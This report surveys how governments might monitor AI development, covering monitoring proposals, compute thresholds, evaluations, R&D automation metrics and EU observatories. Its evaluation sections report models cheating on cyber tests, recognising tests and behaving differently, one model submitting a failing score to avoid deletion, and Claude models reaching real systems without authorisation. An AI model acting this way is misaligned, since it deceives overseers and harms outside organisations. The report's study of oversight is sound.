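# Government capacity to monitor AI development: proposals, institutions and results

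## The case for governments measuring AI progress themselves

A standing monitoring function for artificial intelligence (AI) is a government unit with its own staff that repeatedly measures AI systems and AI research and reports the results to the officials who make policy. Governments have more often learned about AI from expert panels or inquiries that collect evidence, write a report and disband. The most ambitious of these began at the international AI summit that Britain hosted in 2023, where the participating countries agreed to a report on the state of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), that report would summarise existing research and not produce new material. Such a panel can only be as current as the studies it reads, and it cannot fill the gaps where no study exists.

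*Measurement* means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a specific question, such as how often a face recognition system confuses two people. *Monitoring* means repeating measurements over time so that officials can see changes and act on them. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the company that trains it is its *developer*.

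*Information asymmetry* is the gap between what developers know about their systems and what governments know. Part of the gap exists because developers see a new model's abilities months before anyone else. Another part is harder to close. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how developers might argue to a regulator that a model is safe, points out that some of what developers know is tacit and may be difficult to convey even if the law requires them to share it.

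### The 2021 proposal

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made the fullest early case for a standing government function to monitor AI, in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Jess Whittlestone then worked at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. They began with problems that had recently caught governments off guard. Private firms such as Clearview AI had spread face recognition across the world. "Deepfakes" had made it easier to manipulate video. Vision and language systems on the market showed harmful biases, and they linked the recommendation systems of YouTube and Facebook to radicalisation. In each case, companies had released products into mostly unregulated markets, and officials lacked the detailed, timely information needed to scrutinise those products.

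Whittlestone and Clark thought governments could avoid this ignorance. AI researchers publish openly and score their systems on shared tests, called benchmarks, so plenty of data is available to collect. The technologies that troubled governments in 2021 had also been in research and development for well over a decade. And researchers had found "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. These laws can be used to estimate roughly how systems not yet built will perform. Whittlestone and Clark still saw a use for expert panels, mainly on subjects about which very little is known, but argued that a government without continuous monitoring would often fail to notice that it needed one.

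Governments already depend on this kind of measurement in other areas. Inflation figures guide economic policy, traffic counts guide road building, and basic medical data informed daily decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. The comparison with inflation became a standard one, but it makes measuring AI look somewhat easier than it is. Statisticians compiling a price index start from prices, which are already numbers, whereas a score for fairness or robustness (how well a system keeps working in unfamiliar conditions) exists only after somebody has designed a test for it. Much of the proposal therefore concerns paying for measures that did not yet exist.

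Whittlestone and Clark's best example of state measurement comes from face recognition. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that several companies' commercial systems performed inconsistently across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. A year later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, evaluated more than a hundred face recognition systems. It found significant disparities between demographic groups and published an extra 1,200 pages of technical analysis. Gender Shades had built on a dataset and a method that NIST developed earlier, so public money had made the academic work possible. Both were one-off audits, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test the systems on sale continuously, using existing datasets to avoid collecting new pictures of people's faces. Officials could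 then spot products that fell short of a known standard, and companies would have a reason to fix disparities before the next round of results.

The paper proposes that governments monitor both AI systems already in use, including their effects on people, and new capabilities. Monitoring capabilities means tracking which research fields attract attention, where scores are rising, how much computing power and data the leading systems use, and how mature a technique has become in an area that matters to a particular ministry, such as medical diagnosis or cyberattack. This gives governments more time to act. The paper argues that anyone following computer vision benchmarks in the years before 2021 could have foreseen commercial face recognition and funded work on its biases sooner. This argument relies on hindsight, but the NIST tests make it plausible that a government could have done the work.

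The paper describes six uses for the resulting data:

- Checking that products comply with regulation, and that they go on complying. Companies keep updating deployed systems, so a single check at release soon goes stale.
- Ranking products, for example by fairness or by energy use, in the manner of the Energy Star label for efficient appliances. Buyers learn something, and companies compete for a good place.
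- Giving impact assessments and audits a set of agreed measures. Without government involvement, the authors feared, industry would write the standards and mark its own work.
- Comparing a country's AI research and industry with those of other countries.
- Steering research money. A field with rising scores and few papers may be a bargain, while a field with many papers and flat scores may need more targeted help.
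- Early warning. For language models, computing power relates directly to potential impact, so a government that knows where large amounts of it are in use has some idea of who will soon have a highly capable system.

Whittlestone and Clark gave three reasons for governments to measure AI progress themselves, even though universities and companies already produce most of the data. First, an in-house team can shape its questions around the decisions ministers face, and it works close to the people who make them. Second, the work trains public servants who understand the technology and can advise the rest of government. Third, the government gains datasets and tools that it can adapt to new purposes, which makes it less dependent on outsiders.

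They proposed a hybrid model in which the government sets the objectives and keeps the core infrastructure (the combined datasets, search tools and indexes), while universities and contractors do part of the work, especially where it needs deep technical expertise. The scheme could range from extra funds for teams in existing agencies to a new department. They thought the most natural failure would be a measurement body that connects to the wrong parts of government and produces figures no one uses, so they advised starting with small pilots, each tied to a policy problem and to named officials who want the answer.

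The suggested pilots are modest. One would examine which groups AI datasets leave out and pay for new data to fill the gaps. Others would count research output by country, hold competitions in areas such as industrial robotics, or fund better assessment methods in commercially important fields. There are also proposals to track the use of AI for specific work tasks, to see how jobs might change, and its adoption in each sector. The last two pilots would create a national record of harms caused by AI and measure how much of the world's talent, data and computing power each major actor controls.

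The paper proposed similarly modest access to information. In a footnote, it envisaged governments regularly analysing what is commercially available, without seeking more information than a standard customer could expect to get. It explicitly did not seek privileged access to companies' internal intellectual property. It allowed some exceptions for national security, where monitoring might use classified data or confidential exchanges with industry about emerging threats. The restriction mattered little in 2021, because developers still published a good deal about how they had built their largest models.

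Whittlestone and Clark ended with three predictions of what would follow if governments built nothing:

- Companies would exploit the absence of monitoring to deploy technology that harms third parties, and governments would lack the tools to respond.
- Information asymmetries would widen, and deployments would surprise policymakers into hurried, imprecise and uninformed lawmaking.
- Others would fill the gap. Most likely the private sector would pay for measurement schemes that serve narrow commercial interests.

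These predictions are hard to score, partly because governments later built some of what the authors had asked for. The prediction of surprise has the most evidence behind it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) recalls that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, including those behind modern chatbots. The prediction about commercial measurement looks only partly right. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, surveyed existing trackers in *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023). Venture capitalists wrote one of the best known, the annual *State of AI Report*, but Stanford University, small nonprofits and the European Commission's own research centre ran others. The institute worried less about commercial bias in these projects than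 about their fragility, because some relied on volunteers or a handful of people and had no guarantee of continuing.

### From public data to private information

The 2021 proposal depended on the public record being rich enough to be worth collecting, and for a while it was. Clark (2023), in *Information Markets and AI Development*, a book chapter published in January of that year, still looked mainly to the technical literature. He described how AI researchers use measurements to regulate themselves informally, and recommended "technical observatories", public infrastructure that would follow AI publications and feed the findings into policy. He wrote with more urgency than in 2021, saying that companies were beginning to deploy AI on a large scale just as most governments' capacity to understand it was declining, and that the field's benchmarks were losing their relevance at an increasing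 rate.

Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4, then its flagship model. The technical report gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepted that a company can have good reasons for such secrecy, since the details could help competitors copy a model or speed the spread of dangerous capabilities. But it objected that the decision now lay entirely with the company. Officials with ordinary customer access could still test GPT-4, but they could no longer learn what had gone into it, which was one of the better guides to what would come next.

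By June 2023 Whittlestone had moved on from the customer's view. That month *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, a post she wrote with Mulani for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, said the British government had a "foresight gap". It argued that the government could not see advances coming and had therefore made hasty, panicked policy after the launch of ChatGPT. The post proposed that developers voluntarily send the government a "training run report" on each of their largest or most general models. The report would give the computing power and training time, the number, type and location of the chips, and the results of every evaluation the company had run, including those for dangerous abilities such as designing weapons. The company would file a first version before training began, ideally at least a month before, and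 fuller versions during training and before and after release. The post suggested that a policy manager and two technical experts could run the pilot.

That same week, three leading developers had promised the British government early access to their models, but Mulani and Whittlestone explained why this would not be enough. The reports would include results of tests that officials did not yet have the skill to run, and facts that nobody can discover by using a model, such as the resources that went into it. They would also arrive while the developer was still training the model, when there was more time to prepare. Mulani and Whittlestone saw two dangers in their scheme. Sensitive details might leak to competitors or criminals, and a company that had to report every bad result might run fewer tests. To reduce the second danger, they suggested assurances about how officials could use the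 information, and perhaps some protection from liability.

In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, in a study supported by a British government research programme, argued that a state, unlike a university or nonprofit, can act as a trusted intermediary for commercial secrets and can pass a law if companies decline to share them. The institute suggested standard disclosures about training data and computing power, which cloud providers would ask to see before renting out machines for training. If voluntary arrangements failed, companies whose systems crossed a risk threshold would have a statutory duty to disclose. The pilots it proposed for the immediate term were milder: a national repository of AI harms, regular figures on the use of computing power, and a request that developers tell the government when they planned a large training run. In a survey the institute cited of 51 experts from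 developers, universities and civil society, 96% agreed that frontier developers should report safety incidents and near misses to the state.

"Regulatory visibility" became the usual name for this demand after *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made it one of three building blocks for regulating frontier models, along with safety standards and the means to enforce them. The paper listed four ways to get it: voluntary disclosure, mandatory reporting, audits, and legal protection for whistleblowers. It argued that private trackers, which provided most visibility at the time, were no substitute for a strategic effort by the state. Whittlestone and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among its 24 authors. Their involvement is some evidence that the demand was not hostile to industry, though it also raises the suspicion that large companies can live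 with rules that burden smaller rivals. The paper warned that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and that regulators without enough expertise may come under the influence of the companies they oversee.

Within two years, the proposals had expanded from collecting public information to obtaining information that only developers had. Practice changed more slowly, and *AI Model Registries* (2024), which proposed national registers of advanced models, still described governments as dependent on what developers volunteered.

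### Can anyone monitor a surprise?

All of these proposals assume that there is something for officials to find out. Howell (2024) questioned that assumption in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Every regulator knows less than the companies it regulates, but she argued that AI companies are themselves still discovering what their systems can do. She drew on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot. By her count, the word "risk" appears 767 times in the final text of the EU's AI Act and 101 times in the October 2023 US executive order on AI. The order never mentions uncertainty, and the Act mentions only legal uncertainty. The EU and the US were about to hire many people to check risk management plans, although the worst surprises might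 be ones that no plan could cover.

Her premise is sound, and advocates of monitoring had made the same point. Anderljung and colleagues called it the "unexpected capabilities problem". As language models grew, some abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, seemed to appear suddenly, although researchers dispute how sudden the jumps were. Users discovered others only after a model's release. They found, for example, that a model solved more problems if they asked it to reason step by step. Years after OpenAI launched GPT-3, one user discovered a string of characters that made it malfunction.

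Advocates instead conclude from these cases that if nobody can forecast what a model will do, somebody should be testing models all the time, so that new abilities are discovered soon after they appear. Five months before Howell wrote, the UK government had given its AI Safety Institute the mission to "minimise surprise" from unexpected advances, with evaluations as an early warning system for some of the most concerning risks. Such a unit does not need to know beforehand how likely an advance is. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) places the approach in an older tradition of planning under deep uncertainty, sometimes called "monitor-and-adapt", which already shapes US defence planning, financial supervision and Dutch flood protection. Planners in these fields look for capabilities that would hold up across many possible futures rather than betting on the most likely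 one. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly requires its framework to remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, and uses monitoring to detect when new kinds of harm or dependency become plausible.

This answers Howell only in part, because a test finds only the kind of thing its designer thought to look for. Anderljung and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to test a general model exhaustively. The UK government conceded that evaluations might miss the limits of a system's capabilities, and its institute would not certify any system as safe. Even *The Closing Window* (2026), which urges governments to track AI capabilities so they know when to restrain development, says that work on threat models is at an early stage and that benchmarks often miss important abilities. Officials may therefore have a score and still not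 know how much danger it represents. Someone has to judge what to test and what a result means. Howell reached a similar conclusion. She did not reject monitoring, but said the monitors would need practical knowledge of firms and industries as well as AI.

Early warning also requires timely information about what happens inside AI companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) judges that annual assessments will come too late to inform decisions if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. It identifies the degree to which AI accelerates AI research as the indicator most relevant to rapid gains, and developers are best placed to observe this. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) describe how developers use their most capable systems in-house before customers have access to them, often with fewer safeguards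 and with access to the company's own code. Anthropic's chief executive had recently said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. Outsiders cannot learn about systems used only in-house from user reports and press coverage, as they can with products on the market. Nuclear regulators station inspectors on site, and drug companies submit trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before they begin testing. Kwon and Casper found that AI oversight faces a circular problem, because regulators need information that they could compel developers to provide only if oversight were already in place.

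The customer-level access proposed in 2021 begins only on the day of release, which is a serious handicap for a unit meant to find surprises early. By September 2026, proposals went much further. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers give evaluators continuous, employee-level access to internal systems, staff and documents, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The chief executives of frontier companies had recently committed to hosting such assessments. The evaluators would be independent third parties, however, not government staff.

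## What a monitoring function should track

Even with an employee's access to an AI company, an evaluator needs to know what to look at. A monitoring function could track five kinds of information: the inputs to AI development, the capabilities of models, the automation of research inside developers, deployment, and incidents. The kinds that give earlier notice are usually less detailed. For example, spending on chips rises long before a model exists but reveals little about what the model will do. Incidents show exactly what a model did, but by then it is too late to prevent them.

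| Group | What to measure | Who holds the data | When notice comes | Easiest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Training compute, chips, data centres, talent, spending | Developers, chip makers and cloud companies; some is public | Months or years before release | Assuming that the same inputs always buy the same ability |
| Capabilities | Scores on benchmarks and evaluations | Developers and outside testers | Late in training with the developer's help, otherwise at release | Treating a score as a fixed property of the model |
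| Research automation | AI's share of research work, spending and decisions | Almost only developers | Before the next generation of models | Equating more automation with faster progress |
| Deployment and use | Users, tasks, sectors | Developers, customers, statistical agencies | After release | Overlooking models that only the developer uses |
| Incidents | Number, cause and severity | Developers, testers, victims | After a harm or near miss | Reading better detection as a rise in harm |

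### Inputs

Whittlestone and Clark thought inputs could sometimes give earlier signs of progress than performance scores, because developers have to gather data, hire people and secure chips before they have a model to test. In computer vision, for instance, companies had moved from training on millions of images to training on billions. A sharp fall in the cost of a useful kind of dataset could also mean that products were coming soon.

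Chips are the easiest input to count, because they are physical objects and few factories make the best ones. According to *The Closing Window*, most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and satellite images, power infrastructure and supply-chain records could help reveal chips elsewhere. But smuggled chips may leave no formal record, and states may refuse to open military sites. A chip count is also a better guide to training than to use, because a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few.

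Headcounts and hiring trends are partly public, through sites such as LinkedIn, but hard to interpret. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that companies also change their hiring in response to funding and labour markets. AI tools can make researchers more valuable as long as some essential task still needs a human, so employment could stay high while AI takes over most of the work. Spending is also ambiguous, since it can rise because of a bigger training run, more expensive chips or waste.

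### Training compute: a worked example

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and several laws use it to decide which models to regulate. For a standard language model, engineers estimate it as:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

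6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP)

This is above the EU's line of 10²⁵ FLOP and below the 10²⁶ line in US rules.

The developer is the first to know how much compute a training run will use. Large runs take months of planning and need reserved hardware, so the company could inform officials before training begins. Outsiders can calculate the figure only if they know both inputs, and Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many frontier companies stopped disclosing compute for pre-training, the main phase of learning from text.

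Even an exact compute figure is an incomplete guide to a model's capability. The formula assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the example model used 40 billion parameters per token, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds, although the model would probably be much more capable than a dense one with 40 billion parameters.

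The sum also omits the reinforcement learning that developers apply after pre-training, in which the model attempts problems and learns from how well it did. Suppose the dense model generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them. Generating takes about two operations per parameter per token and training another six, which adds 8 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting only the original dataset would miss almost a third of the total.

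Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses when it answers. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning can solve problems it would get wrong if it answered immediately. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that this extra computation can raise a model's effective capabilities far beyond what its training compute would suggest.

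Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, also makes the compute figure misleading. A student model with 20 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens needs 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, 150 times less than the first example. Part of its ability comes from the stronger model's training, which the figure doesn't include.

Any fixed compute threshold also becomes less useful over time, as researchers find ways to get the same capability from less computation. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a developer could match the example model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP after about 14 months. At the fastest, it would take less than four months. Training compute can help officials decide which models to examine first, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous those models are.

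### Capabilities, and why scores decay

Capability scores are closer to what officials want to know. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) draws on the institute's work with more than 30 frontier systems. One useful measure is the time horizon, which Chan and colleagues recommend reporting. It is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes at a set success rate such as 50% or 80%. Unlike a percentage score, it has no maximum, but measuring it requires writing longer tasks as models improve.

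Whittlestone and Clark suggested tracking tests in pairs. For example, an ordinary image-recognition benchmark would measure progress, and a harder version made of deceptive photographs or cartoons would show whether reliability was keeping up. They also suggested comparing whole fields. If AI for cyberattack advanced much faster than AI for cyberdefence, a government might put more money into defence.

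Test scores become less informative as tests age. Once models get nearly everything right, a test is saturated and can no longer measure further improvement. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had saturated all of the company's cyber evaluations. Many evaluations also come from public code, competitions and research papers, which developers may collect as training data, and a model trained on this material can score well from memory.

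Weak elicitation causes the opposite error. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance, for example by supplying suitable tools and instructions, and testers who do too little of it will underestimate the model. In July 2026 some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) added that soaring compute costs were limiting their work. Models can also cheat on tests. All five models that the UK institute tested on cyber tasks did so, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Because leaks and cheating raise scores while poor elicitation lowers them, officials cannot correct for all these errors by adjusting scores in one direction.

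### Models that suspect a test

Some models now recognise tests and behave differently in them. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported rates of test awareness of 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers suppressed this awareness and rarer when they induced it. Behavioural tests may therefore make a model look safer than it is.

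Capability tests can go wrong for the same reason. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. Testers also cannot count on a model to disclose that it suspects a test. In UK institute tests that IAPS cites, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

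AISI published its latest findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. The institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

Anthropic uses a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of the test was linked to a concrete choice. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reported that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

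Wondering about a test, identifying one correctly and changing a decision because of it are different events, so a graph joining 80%, 96% and 43% would be meaningless. A high rate of suspicion is also hard to interpret unless testers know how often the same model suspects a test during ordinary work. Officials most need to know how much the suspicion changes behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of this for Mythos 5.2. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argued in May that to deal with the problem, outside evaluators need "white-box" access, which would let them examine and alter a model's internal workings as well as read its output.

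### The automation of AI research

Outsiders know how much AI is speeding up AI research mainly from what developers choose to publish. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The report, produced by the Anthropic Institute, also described a test Anthropic runs on every model, in which the model has to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

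Code volume is a crude guide to progress, since engineers can ship eight times as much code without making eight times the progress. Later figures describe AI's role in the work itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development by August 2026. On the scale Anthropic used, an AI system leads when it completes most of a task from a general request while a human supervises and approves the result, though the human can approve work without understanding it. OpenAI has published similar data, but neither company has proposed a level at which these figures would trigger limits.

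In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics covering how much research AI does, how fast AI advances and how well people still oversee the process.

| Metric | What it records | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI performance on AI R&D evaluations | Scores on tasks such as replicating a paper or choosing which idea to test | Tests omit much of the messiness of real research |
| 2. Comparison with humans and mixed teams | Performance of AI alone, humans alone and both together | Results depend on the skill of the people |
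| 3. Oversight red-teaming | Percentage of staged sabotage attempts that the company's safeguards catch | Says nothing about whether AI would try unprompted |
| 4. Misalignment evaluations | Tendencies such as sabotage, feigned compliance and exploiting flaws in a task's scoring | Models recognise tests |
| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly percentage fall in the compute needed for a given score | Does not identify the cause of the gain |
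| 6. Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of AI use and time saved | Subjective |
| 7. AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Staff may understate it |
| 8. Researcher time allocation | Time per activity, from tracking software | Time is not output, and staff lose privacy |
| 9. Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-produced work with defects, by level of review | Companies may define defects differently |
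| 10. AI subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts to undermine research | Some attempts escape detection |
| 11. Researcher headcount and performance | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Hiring changes for other reasons |
| 12. Distribution of compute usage | FLOP per activity, including training, experiments and internal use | Companies may classify activities differently |
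| 13. Capital share of R&D spending | Compute costs as a percentage of all R&D spending | Chip prices also affect it |
| 14. AI permission lists | Actions AI may take, with the human approval each requires | Practice may differ from the rules |

The paper recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals, and names four promising metrics: AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of compute and the capital share. The capital share is the percentage of R&D spending that goes to compute. It should rise if AI replaces researchers, but it will also rise if chips become more expensive. The distribution of compute helps to distinguish these explanations, because a price rise alone would not shift compute from customers to a developer's own AI agents.

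Many of the metrics record automation that has already happened, and progress may not rise smoothly with them. AI could do nearly all research tasks while one remaining human task, such as setting the direction of research, limited the pace of progress. Automating that task could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation for fear of government intervention, so Chan and colleagues want independent organisations to help check the data.

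### Models in internal use

Officials also need to know which models are doing this research, and as Kwon and Casper found, only the developer can tell them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposed that developers give selected government bodies a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, before staff start using the model. Officials might also see the rules on who may use it and how. A year later Charnock and colleagues drew up a more specific list:

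- On capabilities, developers would explain how internal models relate to public ones and give scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research engineering and programming. They would state what share of internal computation the models take up, as a monthly average, and report any step change in fields such as cyberattack.
- On usage, they would list the tasks and say whether models typically run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering. They would also give the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews.
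- On safety, they would describe their safeguards and their attempts to defeat them, and report test results on misalignment and on how easily people can monitor the model.
- On governance, they would name forbidden uses, the number and seniority of staff with access, the behaviours they watch for and their planned responses.

Developers would update the benchmark scores at every major change of internal model or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Sensitive details would go to regulators or trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements, and the public would get summaries. The paper acknowledges that companies may still hesitate to report practices that regulators would find alarming.

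### Deployment and incidents

Deployment data is plentiful but arrives late. Developers' logs show what customers use AI for, and surveys show how widely an occupation has adopted it. Companies also publish rough figures. In early 2026 Alphabet said that AI generated half of Google's new code, and by October Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were all reporting 75% or more. Such figures are comparable only if companies count AI-written code in the same way. Usage data also helps measure how dependent an economy is on AI. *The Closing Window* warns that the greater this dependence, the more costly any later restraint will seem.

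Incident counts depend on how thoroughly someone searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cyber evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three cases and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while preparing records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, the company noticed that its search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

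A monthly incident chart would have shown no incidents for January until seven months later. It would also have made Anthropic look worse than a company that had never looked for any. Incident figures therefore need to be published with how many records the developer examined and how it examined them.

### What governments need to know, and by when

*The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, suggests that governments need some of this information before it is too late to act on it. Its author, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they agreed that they should. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse. Two of these, continued algorithmic progress and new methods that include heavier computation at the time of use, would make compute thresholds less effective. The other three are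 developing a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing it, and releasing a model that can run and copy itself without human help. He rates another six developments as difficult to reverse, such as losing track of existing chips, and four as reversible, such as the political influence of AI companies.

Most of his deadlines fall well before a model goes on sale. Governments should locate existing chips while most computing power is still in large data centres, and track new chips while only a few factories make them. They should also recognise, before a developer trains a model, that it could automate AI research or directly cause a catastrophe. Once the model is trained, nobody could prove that every copy had been deleted, and a copy could run on a few chips. By this reasoning, testing a finished model before release comes too late for the worst cases.

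At a minimum, Barnett would require developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and would protect whistleblowers. Further options include staff interviews and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. He also wants governments to follow progress in other countries. But he concedes there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows a model's capabilities before training, or how far chips can spread before tracking fails, so he advises acting early.

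Readers who doubt that AI will become catastrophically dangerous need not accept these deadlines, and Barnett says that comprehensive monitoring of training is less useful to governments content with weaker assurance. His ranking by reversibility is still useful to these readers because it shows where delays in monitoring would do the most harm.

### From indicator to warning

A reading works as a warning if officials have decided beforehand how they will respond to it. They need a baseline of earlier readings from the same test, a threshold for how large a departure matters, a named recipient with authority to act, and an agreed response. In an invented example, a developer's own AI agents use 20% of its computing power, and the share has been rising by one point a month. Officials decide that two consecutive readings at least five points above that trend will go to a named director, who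 must demand an explanation within 14 days and arrange tests of the internal model. After six months the expected share is 26%, so a reading of 31% meets the threshold.

Setting thresholds is the hardest part. Chan and colleagues describe some that developers set for themselves. OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement is a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. An Anthropic threshold refers to compressing two years of AI progress into one. These thresholds describe important consequences, but they are hard to measure and the company can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among its changes in August. However, one researcher in a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite feared that the more concrete a red line became, the less it would have to do with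 the actual risk.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people instead. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the staff responsible to explain it without AI help. If they could not, its development would stop until they had fixed the problem, and repeated failures would suspend their unit's authority to release anything. The scheme has a clear threshold and an agreed response, but it would operate inside the company, and a government would still need someone to receive the results.

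The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, while its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Earlier models provided a baseline for measuring the jump, but the review came two months after the model appeared in April, and anyone planning by the trend would have expected this ability around November.

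Anthropic judged by its own threshold that the leap was large enough to restrict the model, and chose to give it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the company also disclosed the leap before release. By then, however, its staff had used the model widely late in its development, and reported that it made them four times as productive on average.

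A register of training compute might have flagged a large new model, but it could not have revealed a jump in hacking ability, and customers' reports would have come even later. The disclosure list by Charnock and colleagues includes step changes in the cyberattack capability of models in internal use. If Anthropic had been required to report this to a named official with a plan for protecting critical software, the government could have started work while only the company was using the model.

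## European and national observatories built on public data

The first bodies that governments built to monitor AI were observatories, which are public bodies or programmes that collect and publish data on AI, mostly from open sources. They had no regulatory powers and no right to demand reports from developers. The European Commission launched one of the earliest, AI Watch, in December 2018, more than two years before Whittlestone and Clark published their proposal. Germany's labour ministry launched its own in March 2020.

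### AI Watch

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, ran AI Watch with DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, whose officials had come up with the idea. AI Watch was meant to monitor the progress of the Coordinated Plan on AI, which the Commission and the member states had just agreed. Desruelle, Delipetrev and colleagues (2020), in *AI Watch 2019 Activity Report*, list its subjects: Europe's industrial and research capacity, national AI strategies, technical progress, and the use of AI in business and public services. They also promise an "independent assessment" of AI's effects on growth, jobs, education and society. Its independence was limited, because the Commission was paying for an assessment of its own plan. A steering group of member state representatives, which met twice in 2019, gave guidance and helped check information about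 national strategies.

The team had to define AI before they could count anything. They started from a definition by an EU expert group, used software to scan a large body of AI literature, and read 55 key documents from policy, research and industry, with definitions dating from 1955 to 2019. From these they built a short taxonomy with a list of keywords for each core field of AI. A computer could then search patents for those keywords, which made the counts repeatable. However, a new technique with a new name could go uncounted until somebody updated the list.

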